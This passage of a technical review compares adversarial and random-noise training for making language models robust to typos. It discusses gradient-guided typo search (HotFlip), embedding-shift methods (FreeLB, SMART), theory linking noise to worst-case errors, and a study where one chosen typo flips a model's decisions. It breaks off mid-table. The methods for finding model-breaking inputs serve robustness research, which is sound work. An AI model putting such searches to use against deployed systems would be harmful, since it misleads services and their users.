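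The shifted embeddings usually match no real token, so Miyato and colleagues proposed the method as a way to prevent overfitting, not as a defence against altered text.

### Choosing a real edit

Cohen and colleagues' version for typos also begins with the gradient on the clean text.

1. Compute the gradient *g* as before.
2. Pick one type of edit at random, such as deleting a letter.
3. Apply it at every position in the text, which gives one variant *z* per position.
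4. Score each variant by the rise in loss that the gradient predicts, *g* · (*E*(*z*) − *E*(*x*)), where *E* looks up the embeddings and *x* is the clean text.
5. Train on the variant with the highest score, using the original answer.

Suppose someone sends a booking assistant the single word "hotel", and the program has picked deletion. The scores below are invented.

| Variant | Predicted rise in loss | True rise in loss |
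|---|---|---|
| otel | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| htel | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| hoel | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| hotl | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| hote | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The program trains the model to answer "hoel" as it would answer "hotel". The variant "htel" actually does the most damage, but the program could identify it only by running the model on all five. Once the model has learned to handle "hoel", that variant's score should fall, and a later search may pick "htel" instead.

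The prediction saves many runs of the model on longer texts. Trying every one-letter replacement in the flight request would take 875 runs, whereas *HotFlip* ranks them all after one run forwards to get the loss and one backwards to get the gradient. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) found a rank correlation of 0.61 between such predictions and the true rise in loss on German sentences. The predictions are therefore good enough to find harmful edits, though often not the most harmful one.

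Their model took individual letters as input. The prediction is probably less accurate in a model that takes tokens, because one edit can split a word into several tokens. For example, swapping two letters of "reactivate" gives "reactviate", which the tokenizer splits into "react", "via" and "te". The formula subtracts one sequence of embeddings from another, which is a problem when their lengths differ, and Cohen and colleagues don't explain how they align them. They also found that these edits move the embeddings far from the original, and a straight-line prediction is least reliable over long distances. Their "worst-case" edits are therefore better described as edits predicted to be bad, based on the gradient.

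### FreeLB, SMART and A2T

After *HotFlip*, much of the work on adversarial training for text returned to embeddings and aimed at higher accuracy on clean text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, replaced the single shift with several smaller ones. Starting from a small random shift, the program takes *K* steps that each raise the loss, and adjusts the parameters once at the end:

$$\delta_t=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\frac{g_{t-1}}{\lVert g_{t-1}\rVert}\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(e+\delta_{t-1}),y\big)$$

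Here *g* is the gradient at the current shift, α is the length of a step, and Π shortens the shift if its total length exceeds ε. In the second formula, τ sets how far the parameters move. Each backward run computes the gradients for both the embeddings and the parameters, so the program keeps the parameter gradients from every step and averages them. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and the score of a larger model, RoBERTa, from 88.5 to 88.8.

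Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, penalised changes in the model's output instead of wrong answers to shifted inputs. For each example, the training loss is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(e),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(e+\delta)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(e)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(e)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(e+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. SMART is a form of consistency training in which the second version of the input is shifted in the way that changes the model's output most. It also limits how much the model's outputs can change from one update to the next. SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a large set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a much smaller set of such questions.

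*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) returns to editing text. Its method, A2T, uses the gradient to find the words that matter most to the model's answer and replaces them one by one with near-synonyms. It makes new examples once per pass through the data, and only for part of the training set. Generating the examples took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for an earlier attack called TextFooler. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the A2T attack changed 42.9% of an ordinary BERT model's answers, but only 12.7% after the model was trained on A2T examples. When the training data instead included a similar number of reviews altered without a search, the attack succeeded 29.5% to 33.1% of the time.

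None of these three methods trained on typos.

### Small Data, Big Noise

Cohen and colleagues applied adversarial training to models fine-tuned on few examples. In most of their experiments, they trained only a small share of each model's parameters, a common way to save memory. The best-known method of this kind, LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them.

Their main typo test used DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, and 1,000 clean training examples from BLESS, a task in which the model names the relation between two words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

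| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Embeddings shifted to raise the loss | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Random noise in embeddings (NEFTune) | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Worst-case letter edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Typos of a single kind lower the model's accuracy a lot, probably because a pair of words offers little context for working out a misspelt one. Shifting the embeddings hardly helped, whether at random or to do harm. Cohen and colleagues allowed each number in an embedding to move by only 0.0001 at a time, far too little to reach the embeddings of "react", "via" and "te". Letter edits raised accuracy on misspelt words by 4.0 to 6.0 points and barely lowered it on clean ones. The gain is larger than the variation between runs, but it recovers only 15% to 19% of the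 accuracy lost to typos.

Shifting embeddings helped much more on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. The table shows how many points the method added for DeBERTa-v3 on a small part of the data.

| Parameters trained | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| BitFit (bias terms only) | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
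| Adapter (small added modules) | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| All parameters | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that training few parameters concentrates the effect of the adversarial examples, while full fine-tuning overfits to them. A simpler explanation may be that full fine-tuning already scored well and had less room to improve. The paper reports the gains but not the starting scores, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

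In every row, the gain was largest on clean text. With LoRA, the difference between clean and altered questions therefore grew by about 5 to 7 points. The method helped the model learn more about the task from a few examples, which improved results on altered questions too, but it didn't make the model less sensitive to alterations.

This benefit fades as the training data grows. In a related experiment with BERT and LoRA on Banking77, the method raised accuracy from 36.3% to 43.3% with 5% of the data and from 91.6% to 91.8% with all of it. Accuracy also depends heavily on the size of the shift, ε. With 1,000 examples, accuracy was 66.4% after ordinary training and 72.9% with the chosen ε of 0.0001, but 63.0% with an ε ten times larger and 4.4% with one a hundred times larger. The researchers chose this setting after comparing 21, and the 72.9% from that comparison also appears in their main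 results. They may therefore have tuned the method on the test questions, which would make the reported gain somewhat too high.

### Models that write their answers

Cohen and colleagues found that shifting embeddings worked less well when a model had to write an answer instead of choosing a category. For tasks with written answers, they asked GPT-5.2 to write five or ten variants of each training example, with typos, rewording and changes of style. They then ran every variant through the model being trained and kept the one with the highest loss for each example, measuring the loss directly instead of predicting it from the gradient.

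The next table compares this with FreeLB, SMART, embedding noise and EDA, which randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words. Llama-3.2-1B was trained for SQuAD and Llama-2-7B for TweetQA, each with LoRA on 200 examples. SQuAD contains questions about a passage, and its score is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. TweetQA contains questions about Twitter posts, and its score measures word overlap with the reference answers.

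| Training | SQuAD, clean | Words swapped | Sound-alike words | TweetQA, clean | Letters deleted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9 | 32.4 | 47.3 | 68.1 | 51.6 | 56.1 |
| Embedding noise | 59.7 | 32.7 | 48.1 | 69.3 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| EDA | 58.9 | 32.4 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 76.6 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| SMART | 52.6 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 66.7 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
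| Worst of several rewrites | 59.8 | 35.1 | 52.2 | 80.8 | 65.6 | 64.2 |

FreeLB and SMART both scored below ordinary training on SQuAD. On TweetQA, SMART again scored lower, but FreeLB gained 5 to 9 points. In a repeat of the SQuAD test with Qwen-2.5-7B, FreeLB lowered the clean score from 58.0 to 53.9 but slightly raised the score with keyboard typos, from 47.4 to 49.3. Scores in that test varied by two to four points between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The results show that gains on GLUE are a poor guide to how embedding-level training will affect generative models, but not that it fails on them.

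Choosing the worst rewrite had its best result in the Qwen test. The clean score rose from 58.0 to 72.8 and the score with keyboard typos from 47.4 to 69.0, so the loss to typos shrank from 10.6 points to 3.8. Part of the gain may come from the extra text. On TweetQA, GPT-5.2 wrote ten new variants of each of the 200 examples for each of 16 passes, or 32,000 in all, and the model trained on up to 3,200 of them, while EDA made one altered copy of each example. A fair test of the search would train another model on variants picked at random from the same 32,000.

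### Whether the search adds anything

The letter-edit experiment leaves the same question open. Cohen and colleagues trained on seven types of edit, including all three that they tested. Neither their main results nor their appendix compares training on worst-case edits with training on an equal number of random letter edits. EDA is the closest comparison, but it changes whole words, and they used it only on the tasks with written answers. The gain of 4 to 6 points could therefore come from training on misspelt words of any kind. Testing this would mean changing one step of the algorithm so that it picked a variant at random instead of the highest-scoring one.

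Older experiments did include this control. In *HotFlip*, a news classifier misfiled 8.3% of clean articles after ordinary training, 8.6% after training with random letter changes and 7.7% after training with worst-case changes. A search for damaging letter changes fooled these models 98%, 96% and 69% of the time, respectively. Training with worst-case changes clearly helped against another search, but that doesn't show that it helps with accidental typos.

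Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested ordinary errors. They trained translation models on four kinds of letter edit, either random or worst-case, in the proportions found in collections of real misspellings. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Translation into English | Training | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
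| From French | Ordinary | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| | Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 32.6 |
| | Worst-case edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 |
| From German | Ordinary | 31.8 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| | Random edits | 28.3 | 20.2 | 23.8 | 27.4 |
| | Worst-case edits | 31.8 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| From Czech | Ordinary | 26.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| | Random edits | 22.3 | 14.2 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
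| | Worst-case edits | 25.5 | 15.6 | 19.7 | 20.0 |

Training on random edits and training on worst-case edits worked almost equally well when the models were tested on random edits. On keyboard typos, training on random edits produced 82% to 86% of the improvement that training on worst-case edits did. The worst-case models were ahead by 1.4 to 2.7 points on natural errors and keyboard typos, but also by 2.7 to 3.5 points on clean text. Ebrahimi and colleagues say they mixed clean sentences into the worst-case training, but don't say whether they did the same for the random edits. If they didn't, the clean sentences could explain the whole advantage.

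These models were small and lacked the broad training of modern ones, and the edits changed every word, so the percentages won't carry over exactly. Still, they suggest that most of the gain on accidental typos comes from training on typos at all, rather than from searching for the most damaging ones. Recent results with random changes are consistent with this. Tao and colleagues found that training with random noise cut the divergence from 0.30 to 0.17 between a language model's outputs on clean text and on text with 10% character noise. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on randomly chosen splits of words into tokens improved robustness to both random and adversarial changes without any search.

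In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) ran the comparison for synonyms that is missing for letters. They measured the percentage of examples that a model answered correctly and for which two search programs found no synonyms that changed the answer. They used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and a set of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ.

| Added to training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
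|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| One random copy of each example | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| One searched copy | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Twelve random copies | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| Searched copies, renewed at every step | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |

For the same number of copies, the models learned more from searched examples than from random ones. But random copies are so quick to make that a developer can make twelve and do about as well or better, in less time on the two datasets with long texts. Searching again at every step gave by far the best results on IMDB, which supports the idea that the examples have to be updated as the model changes. However, the test also searched for damaging inputs, so it favours models trained on searched examples.

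### When the worst input has a different answer

Unlike random noise, a search for the highest loss tends to favour edits that change the meaning, because such edits make the original answer wrong and so raise the loss. Ivgi and Berant asked 25 graduate students to answer original examples, randomly altered ones and ones altered by a search. On BoolQ, the students were right 89.0% of the time on the originals, 91.5% on the random versions and 83.5% on the search versions. The decline was smaller on the film reviews, at 2 to 3 points. Ivgi and Berant had already tightened their rules for synonyms before this test, because earlier rules had allowed a search to replace "compelling" with "unconvincing".

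Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* how harmful such examples can be. They trained BERT only on film reviews in which a program had replaced words until another model gave the wrong answer. BERT then classified about 15% of clean reviews correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they instead trained it on the same reviews with the last replacement undone, so that the other model was right again, accuracy rose to about 93%. A likely explanation is that the replacements had filled positive reviews with words typical of negative ones, and the reverse, so BERT learned to associate those words with the wrong label.

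Developers normally mix in clean text, which prevents this kind of collapse, but the milder examples still worked better. Combined with embedding shifts, the fully adversarial reviews gave 90.9% accuracy on clean text and 51.5% under attack, while the versions with one word restored gave 92.7% and 53.8%. So the most damaging input isn't necessarily the best one to train on. Typos in ordinary words are less risky than synonyms, but a search that can edit numbers, dates or airport codes will tend to find edits that change the question.

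### Edits compared with embeddings

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared three approaches on BERT: adding altered copies before training, searching for word replacements during training, and shifting embeddings. It used IMDB and a smaller set of film reviews, MR. "Attacked" is the average success rate of four word-replacement attacks, so lower is better. A range covers the methods within an approach.

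| Training | IMDB accuracy | IMDB attacked | MR accuracy | MR attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 62.0 |
| Altered copies, no search | 93.4–93.5 | 41.6–61.0 | 85.0–85.2 | 56.5–60.3 |
| Searched word replacements | 92.6–92.7 | 49.2–59.5 | 83.6–84.6 | 56.1–57.2 |
| Shifted embeddings | 93.2–93.8 | 66.2–71.4 | 86.5–86.6 | 60.5–61.5 |

Searching for word replacements made the models harder to fool and slightly less accurate. Shifting embeddings mostly did the opposite. The best defence on IMDB came from translating reviews into another language and back, which needs no search.

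Embedding shifts may have done poorly because Altinisik and colleagues allowed only very small shifts and three steps. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested FreeLB on SST-2 against the TextBugger attack, it lowered the attack's success rate from 57.8% to 47.7%, while training on word replacements lowered it to 53.9%. A version with no limit on the size of the shift did well with 30 steps, but increasing to 50 lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.0% without making the model noticeably harder to fool. Training on both embedding shifts and word replacements worked best, lowering the attack's success rate to 40.9%.

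All of these comparisons used models about the size of BERT. *Small Data, Big Noise* extends some of the methods to models with 7 billion parameters, but it does not compare letter edits with embedding shifts at that size. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in general terms, in which penalties on changes in the output usually require less computation than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted attacks.

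### Computing cost

The table shows each method's training time as a multiple of the time ordinary fine-tuning takes. The figures come from different models, datasets and machines, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings shifted once | 1.3–1.4 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Letter edits chosen by gradient | 1.4–1.6 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Worst of several rewrites | 1.7–1.9 | Cohen and colleagues |
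| Embeddings shifted in three steps | 1.7–2.1 | Altinisik and colleagues |
| FreeLB | 1.8–3.9 | Ivgi and Berant |
| Letter edits in translation | about 3 | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
| One random synonym copy | 1.5–2.1 | Ivgi and Berant |
| Twelve random synonym copies | 6–13 | Ivgi and Berant |
| A2T and similar word replacement | 12–20 | Altinisik and colleagues |
| Synonym search at every step | 21–271 | Ivgi and Berant |

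The methods near the top need only one or a few extra runs of the model per update, and Cohen and colleagues found that their method used almost no extra memory. These comparisons don't include a training time for SMART, but Altinisik and colleagues timed a method that uses the same kind of penalty with three steps. SMART uses only one step, so it probably takes at most about twice as long as ordinary training.

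Synonym searches are slow because they run the model on one candidate after another, up to 1,000 times per example in Ivgi and Berant's experiments. Longer texts slow them further. Their most thorough search took 21 times as long as ordinary training on SST-2, where reviews average 9 words, and 271 times as long on IMDB, where reviews average 242 words.

The figure for rewrites leaves out the time and money spent on having GPT-5.2 write them, which could easily exceed what it takes to train on 200 examples. The developer spends all of this time and money during training, and the finished model runs as fast as one that had ordinary fine-tuning.

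## Why surviving random errors does not mean surviving the worst one

A developer can test a model on random typos by altering a few thousand prompts and counting the wrong answers. This takes much less computation than searching for the most damaging typo in each prompt, but a model that does well on the random test can still fail on many of those prompts when given the most damaging typo.

### Counting the typos that could go wrong

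Suppose every sentence has 50 possible single edits, and each edit has a 2% chance of making the model fail, independently of the others. A random typo causes a failure 2% of the time. The probability that all 50 edits are harmless is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%, so about 64% of sentences have at least one edit that makes the model fail.

Longer sentences are more likely to have a harmful edit because they can be changed in more ways. With 875 possible one-letter changes, as in the flight request, nearly every sentence would have one. Even if a model handles 1,000 random typos without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% range). At that rate, 93% of sentences with 875 possible edits would have at least one harmful edit.

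All this assumes that failures are independent, and they probably aren't. Two edits to the same word often have similar effects, and the model is so unsure about some sentences that almost any typo changes its answer. The next table shows four ways to distribute the same average failure rate across sentences with 50 possible edits.

| How failures are spread | Random typo fails | Sentences with a harmful edit |
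|---|---|---|
| Exactly one harmful edit in every sentence | 2% | 100% |
| Independent | 2% | 64% |
| A tenth of sentences are fragile, and each edit breaks them 20% of the time | 2% | 10% |
| 2% of sentences break under every edit, the rest under none | 2% | 2% |

Average performance on random typos doesn't show how many sentences have at least one possible typo that would make the model fail. The more the failures cluster in a few sentences, the closer worst-case performance comes to average performance.

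The average also depends on how the test's typos are chosen. Zhao and colleagues found that typos generated without regard to keyboard layout did significantly more harm than keyboard-based ones on tasks that needed reasoning. On tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. A single model can therefore have several "random typo" failure rates. For honest users, the relevant rate is the one for typos they really make, and a harmful edit matters to them mainly if it is a common slip or if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

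### Small shifts in an embedding

A similar gap appears when the change is a small shift in the embeddings. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, and let every number in the embedding move up or down by ε. To a first approximation, the change in loss is

$$\text{worst case: }\ \epsilon\sum_k |g_k|,\qquad \text{random signs: average } 0,\ \text{typical size }\ \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$$

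*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the worst-case formula for the sign-matched shifts described earlier, whose effects add up instead of mostly cancelling out.

The difference is small in the earlier example with three numbers, where the worst-case shift raised the loss by 0.008 and a typical random shift would change it by 0.0055. The standard version of BERT has 768 numbers in each embedding. If their gradients follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the absolute values average about 0.8*s* and add up to about 613*s*, while the square root of the sum of squares is about 27.7*s*. The worst shift therefore raises the loss about 22 times as much as a typical random shift changes it. Across 12 tokens, with 9,216 numbers, the ratio is about 77. Both ratios would be smaller if a few gradients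 were much larger than the rest.

Even a search restricted to a few directions can find a harmful shift much smaller than random noise would have to be. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), if the boundary between two answers is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √*d* times as large as the smallest harmful shift, where *d* is the number of inputs. A search limited to *m* randomly chosen directions needs a shift only √(*d*/*m*) times as large as the smallest. With 768 inputs, random noise would have to be about 28 times as large as the smallest harmful shift, but a search over 12 directions would succeed at 8 times.

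These ratios don't apply to typos, which move embeddings too far for a straight-line prediction to be accurate. If a shift becomes 100 times as large, the straight-line term grows 100-fold, but the next term, which measures curvature, grows 10,000-fold. In the image experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the shifts were small enough for the straight-line term to dominate.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that the gradient was a noisy predictor of which changes would help, even when one whole token was replaced with another. Highly ranked replacements were only slightly more likely to help than others, although they included a disproportionate share of the largest gains. Typos also allow only perhaps a few hundred fixed changes, rather than separate adjustments to 768 numbers, so counting edits models the problem better than adding up gradients.

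### What training with random noise penalises

Training with small random noise does make a model less sensitive to its input. The simplest case is a model that multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w* and should produce *t*. If noise moves the input up or down by η (eta) with equal probability, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12(w(x+\eta)-t)^2+\tfrac12(w(x-\eta)-t)^2\Big]=\tfrac12(wx-t)^2+\tfrac12\eta^2w^2$$

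The first term on the right is the error without noise. The second depends only on how steeply the output changes with the input, so training with noise favours a smaller *w*.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this to neural networks. For *n* training examples, minimising the error with noise is approximately the same as minimising

$$E+\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k^{q}}{\partial x_i^{q}}\right)^2$$

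where *E* is the error on clean inputs and η² is now the variance of the noise. The fraction in brackets is the rate at which output *k* changes with input *i* on example *q*. The result holds under several conditions:

- The noise is small, averages zero and is uncorrelated between inputs.
- The data set is large.
- The network is flexible enough to fit the average correct output for each input, and training reaches the minimum.
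- The error is the squared error.

The third condition removes an extra term that involves curvature. Bishop also derived a version for cross-entropy, the type of loss classifiers use. It weights each squared slope by 1/(*y*(1 − *y*)), where *y* is the model's probability.

With the cross-entropy version of Bishop's penalty, small random noise puts almost no pressure on the model to become steadier where it is already very sure. Log-odds, the logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*), measure how strongly the model favours an answer to which it gives probability *y*. If we write the penalty in terms of slopes in the log-odds, its weight is *y*(1 − *y*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.0001 at 99.99%.

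Adversarial training also penalises sensitivity, but more strongly than training on random noise does when the shifts are small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training equally on clean inputs and worst-case shifts of size ε is approximately the same as adding ε/2 times the sum of the absolute gradients to the loss. Halving ε therefore halves this penalty, whereas Bishop's penalty falls to a quarter when the noise is halved.

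Bishop's theorem assumes that the noise is small and averages to zero. Random noise in the embeddings comes closest to meeting these conditions. Typos meet neither, so the theorem doesn't establish what training on them does.

### The case that the two are linked

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that researchers should not treat the two kinds of robustness as separate problems. They studied image classifiers under Gaussian noise, which adds a random number from a bell curve to every pixel value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the error rate under noise fixes the distance to the nearest error:

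$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1%, that point is −2.33. If σ is 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away.

The photographs in one of their data sets consist of 3,072 numbers each, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, from the original. An error rate of 1% among these copies implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original. This is because, in so many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a flat boundary that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass close to the centre.

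Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but for most test images the formula roughly predicts the distance to the nearest error found by a search. Ford and colleagues also show, without any assumption about the boundary, that if a model has error rate μ under the noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within that same distance of an error. This bound doesn't cover the original clean image.

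Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to changes found by search, and adversarial training improved accuracy under random noise. However, under the most severe reduction in contrast, an adversarially trained model was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Adversarial training also made a classifier of handwritten digits resist small changes found by search, but it did not improve the classifier's accuracy under noise.

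By the same formula, progress on random noise gives limited protection. If training reduced the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.01%, the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.37. At an error rate of one in a million, it would be 0.48, still less than a tenth of the distance to a typical noisy copy.

### What carries over to text

If a random typo sometimes breaks the model on a sentence, a complete search over the same typos will find one that does. So a model is robust to the worst typo in a set only if it handles every typo in that set.

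Testing with random noise is also a useful way to check claims of worst-case robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made harmful changes harder to find, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a text model resists a search for harmful changes but handles random typos no better than an undefended one, its defence may have the same problem.

These distances don't carry over to text, because letters can't change by small amounts. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove a comparable result for inputs made of separate positions, such as letters. If the positions vary independently, most inputs can be turned into ones the model gets wrong by changing a number of positions proportional to √*n*, where *n* is the total number of positions. For texts of 50 letters and an error rate of 2%,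 the bound guarantees that about 15 changed letters are enough for half of all texts. Few sentences would still be readable after that many changes, so the bound is almost uninformative at this length. For 5,000 letters, the figure is about 150 changes, or 3% of the text, which is more informative. But letters in real writing are far from independent, so even this figure is only suggestive.

Random changes can provide a worst-case guarantee if the model uses them when it answers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) classifies a text by making 1,000 copies, deleting most of the words in each at random, and taking a vote across the copies. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, a misspelt word is missing from 90% of the copies. However bad the misspelling is, it can change at most 10% of the votes, so it can't overturn an answer that leads by more than 20 points.

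The guarantee is small and comes with a large drop in accuracy. On restaurant and business reviews averaging 134 words, it covered changes to just under one word on average, counting wrongly classified reviews as zero, and accuracy fell from 69% to 57%. The vote also protects an answer against changes that should alter it, such as inserting "not".

### One model under random and chosen typos

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured both kinds of robustness in one model. They studied typed decision models, which take a message and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. The open model Laya and the commercial model Jev 1.13 had to choose which of five options matched what a voice-assistant user wanted. The random typos were neighbouring-key errors and deleted, doubled or swapped letters. The table gives accuracy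 in per cent.

| | Portuguese, clean | Typos in 10% of words | English, clean | Typos in 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Laya, as released | 73.2 | 68.6 | 81.6 | 75.2 |
| Laya, fine-tuned on clean text | 97.3 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 94.9 |

Random typos lowered the fine-tuned Laya's score by 2.4 to 2.9 points. Brom and Weigang also ran a search that added one typo at a time, always choosing the one that most lowered the model's confidence in its original decision. On 200 Portuguese requests, a single typo changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned model's decisions, two changed 59% and three changed 77.5%. For the released version, the figures were 69%, 88% and 96%. English results were similar. They didn't run the search on Jev, so Jev's small losses from random typos don't show how it would handle typos chosen this way.

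The gap is large, but much smaller than it would be if failures were independent. A request of 20 letters has well over 100 possible typos of these kinds. If each typo independently had a 3% chance of breaking the model, about 95% of requests would have at least one that did. The actual figure is 27.5%, which is what we would expect from only about 11 independent typos per request. This suggests that failures cluster heavily in fragile requests.

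This comparison is rough. Many short requests in the random test contained no typo, so the failure rate per typo is probably above 3%, which would make the clustering stronger. On the other hand, the search may have missed some harmful typos. The second typo also did more damage than the first. If it had been only as likely as the first to change a decision, 47% of decisions would have changed after two typos, but 59% did. The first typo evidently weakened many decisions that it didn't change.

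The harmful typos can look ordinary. The fine-tuned model correctly took "open temperature" as a question about the weather, with 99.93% probability. When the search removed one letter to give "open temprature", the model took it as a request to play music.

High confidence did not mean that a decision would survive the search. The decisions that the search changed had a median probability of 99.99% before the typos. Part of the difficulty is that probabilities near 100% hide large differences in the underlying evidence. In an example from Delaunay (2026), *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability falls only from 98.9% to 94.3%. However, Brom and Weigang found that even the log-odds of decisions that changed after one typo overlapped with those of decisions that survived several. A model's confidence is an estimate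 of whether it is right about the text it received, and it doesn't take misspelt versions of that text into account.

### A confidence threshold set on clean text

Many services let a model act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and send other cases to a person. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds meant to keep at least 95% of automatic decisions correct. They set each threshold on a sample of 1,000 clean requests, using a cautious rule that allows for chance in the sample, and repeated this for 1,000 samples. They then applied the thresholds to other clean requests and to noisy ones, which combined typos in 10% of words with swapped words, missing accents and lower-case text without punctuation. The next table shows how often accuracy among the automatic decisions fell below 95%.

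| | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, Portuguese | 0% | 15% |
| Jev 1.13, English | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, fine-tuned, English | 0% | 97% |

This failure occurred without a search for the worst errors. The fine-tuned Laya was 97.3% accurate on clean Portuguese text, so it could meet the target even with a threshold that left nearly every case to it. On noisy text, its accuracy was 93.9%, and the same threshold let through too many errors. A stricter statistical rule also failed, because such rules account for an unlucky sample but not for a change in how people type. The developer has to set the threshold using messages like those the service will receive, including ones with typos.

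Noise training helped with random errors here too. Brom and Weigang fine-tuned Laya with half of the training requests altered at random and compared it with the same training on clean requests, averaging over three runs. Accuracy on noisy text rose from 93.0% to 94.6% in Portuguese, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to noise, and by 0.8 points in English, with no loss on clean text. They report the search only for the released model and the one fine-tuned on clean text, so it is unknown whether noise training also reduced the number of requests that a single well-chosen typo can break.

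## Whether the training helps on errors it did not include

Users make errors that no noise program imitates, so a developer needs to know whether training on some kinds of error helps with others. Researchers call this "transfer". Many of the experiments described so far can't show transfer, because the researchers tested the models on the same kinds of error they had used in training.

### The dispute in machine translation

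The question first came up with translation programs, which in 2017 were small neural networks trained from scratch on pairs of sentences. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained such programs to translate French, German and Czech talks into English. Their main model built its representation of each word from the word's letters. The synthetic errors included swapped letters ("nosie" for "noise"), fully scrambled letters ("iones") and wrong keys ("noide"). For natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' essays, then replaced every word that had a collected misspelling with one of its misspellings.

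They made an altered copy of the whole training set for each kind of error, trained a model on each copy, and tested every model on every kind of error. The table gives some of the BLEU scores for French.

| Trained on | Clean | Swapped letters | Scrambled letters | Wrong keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
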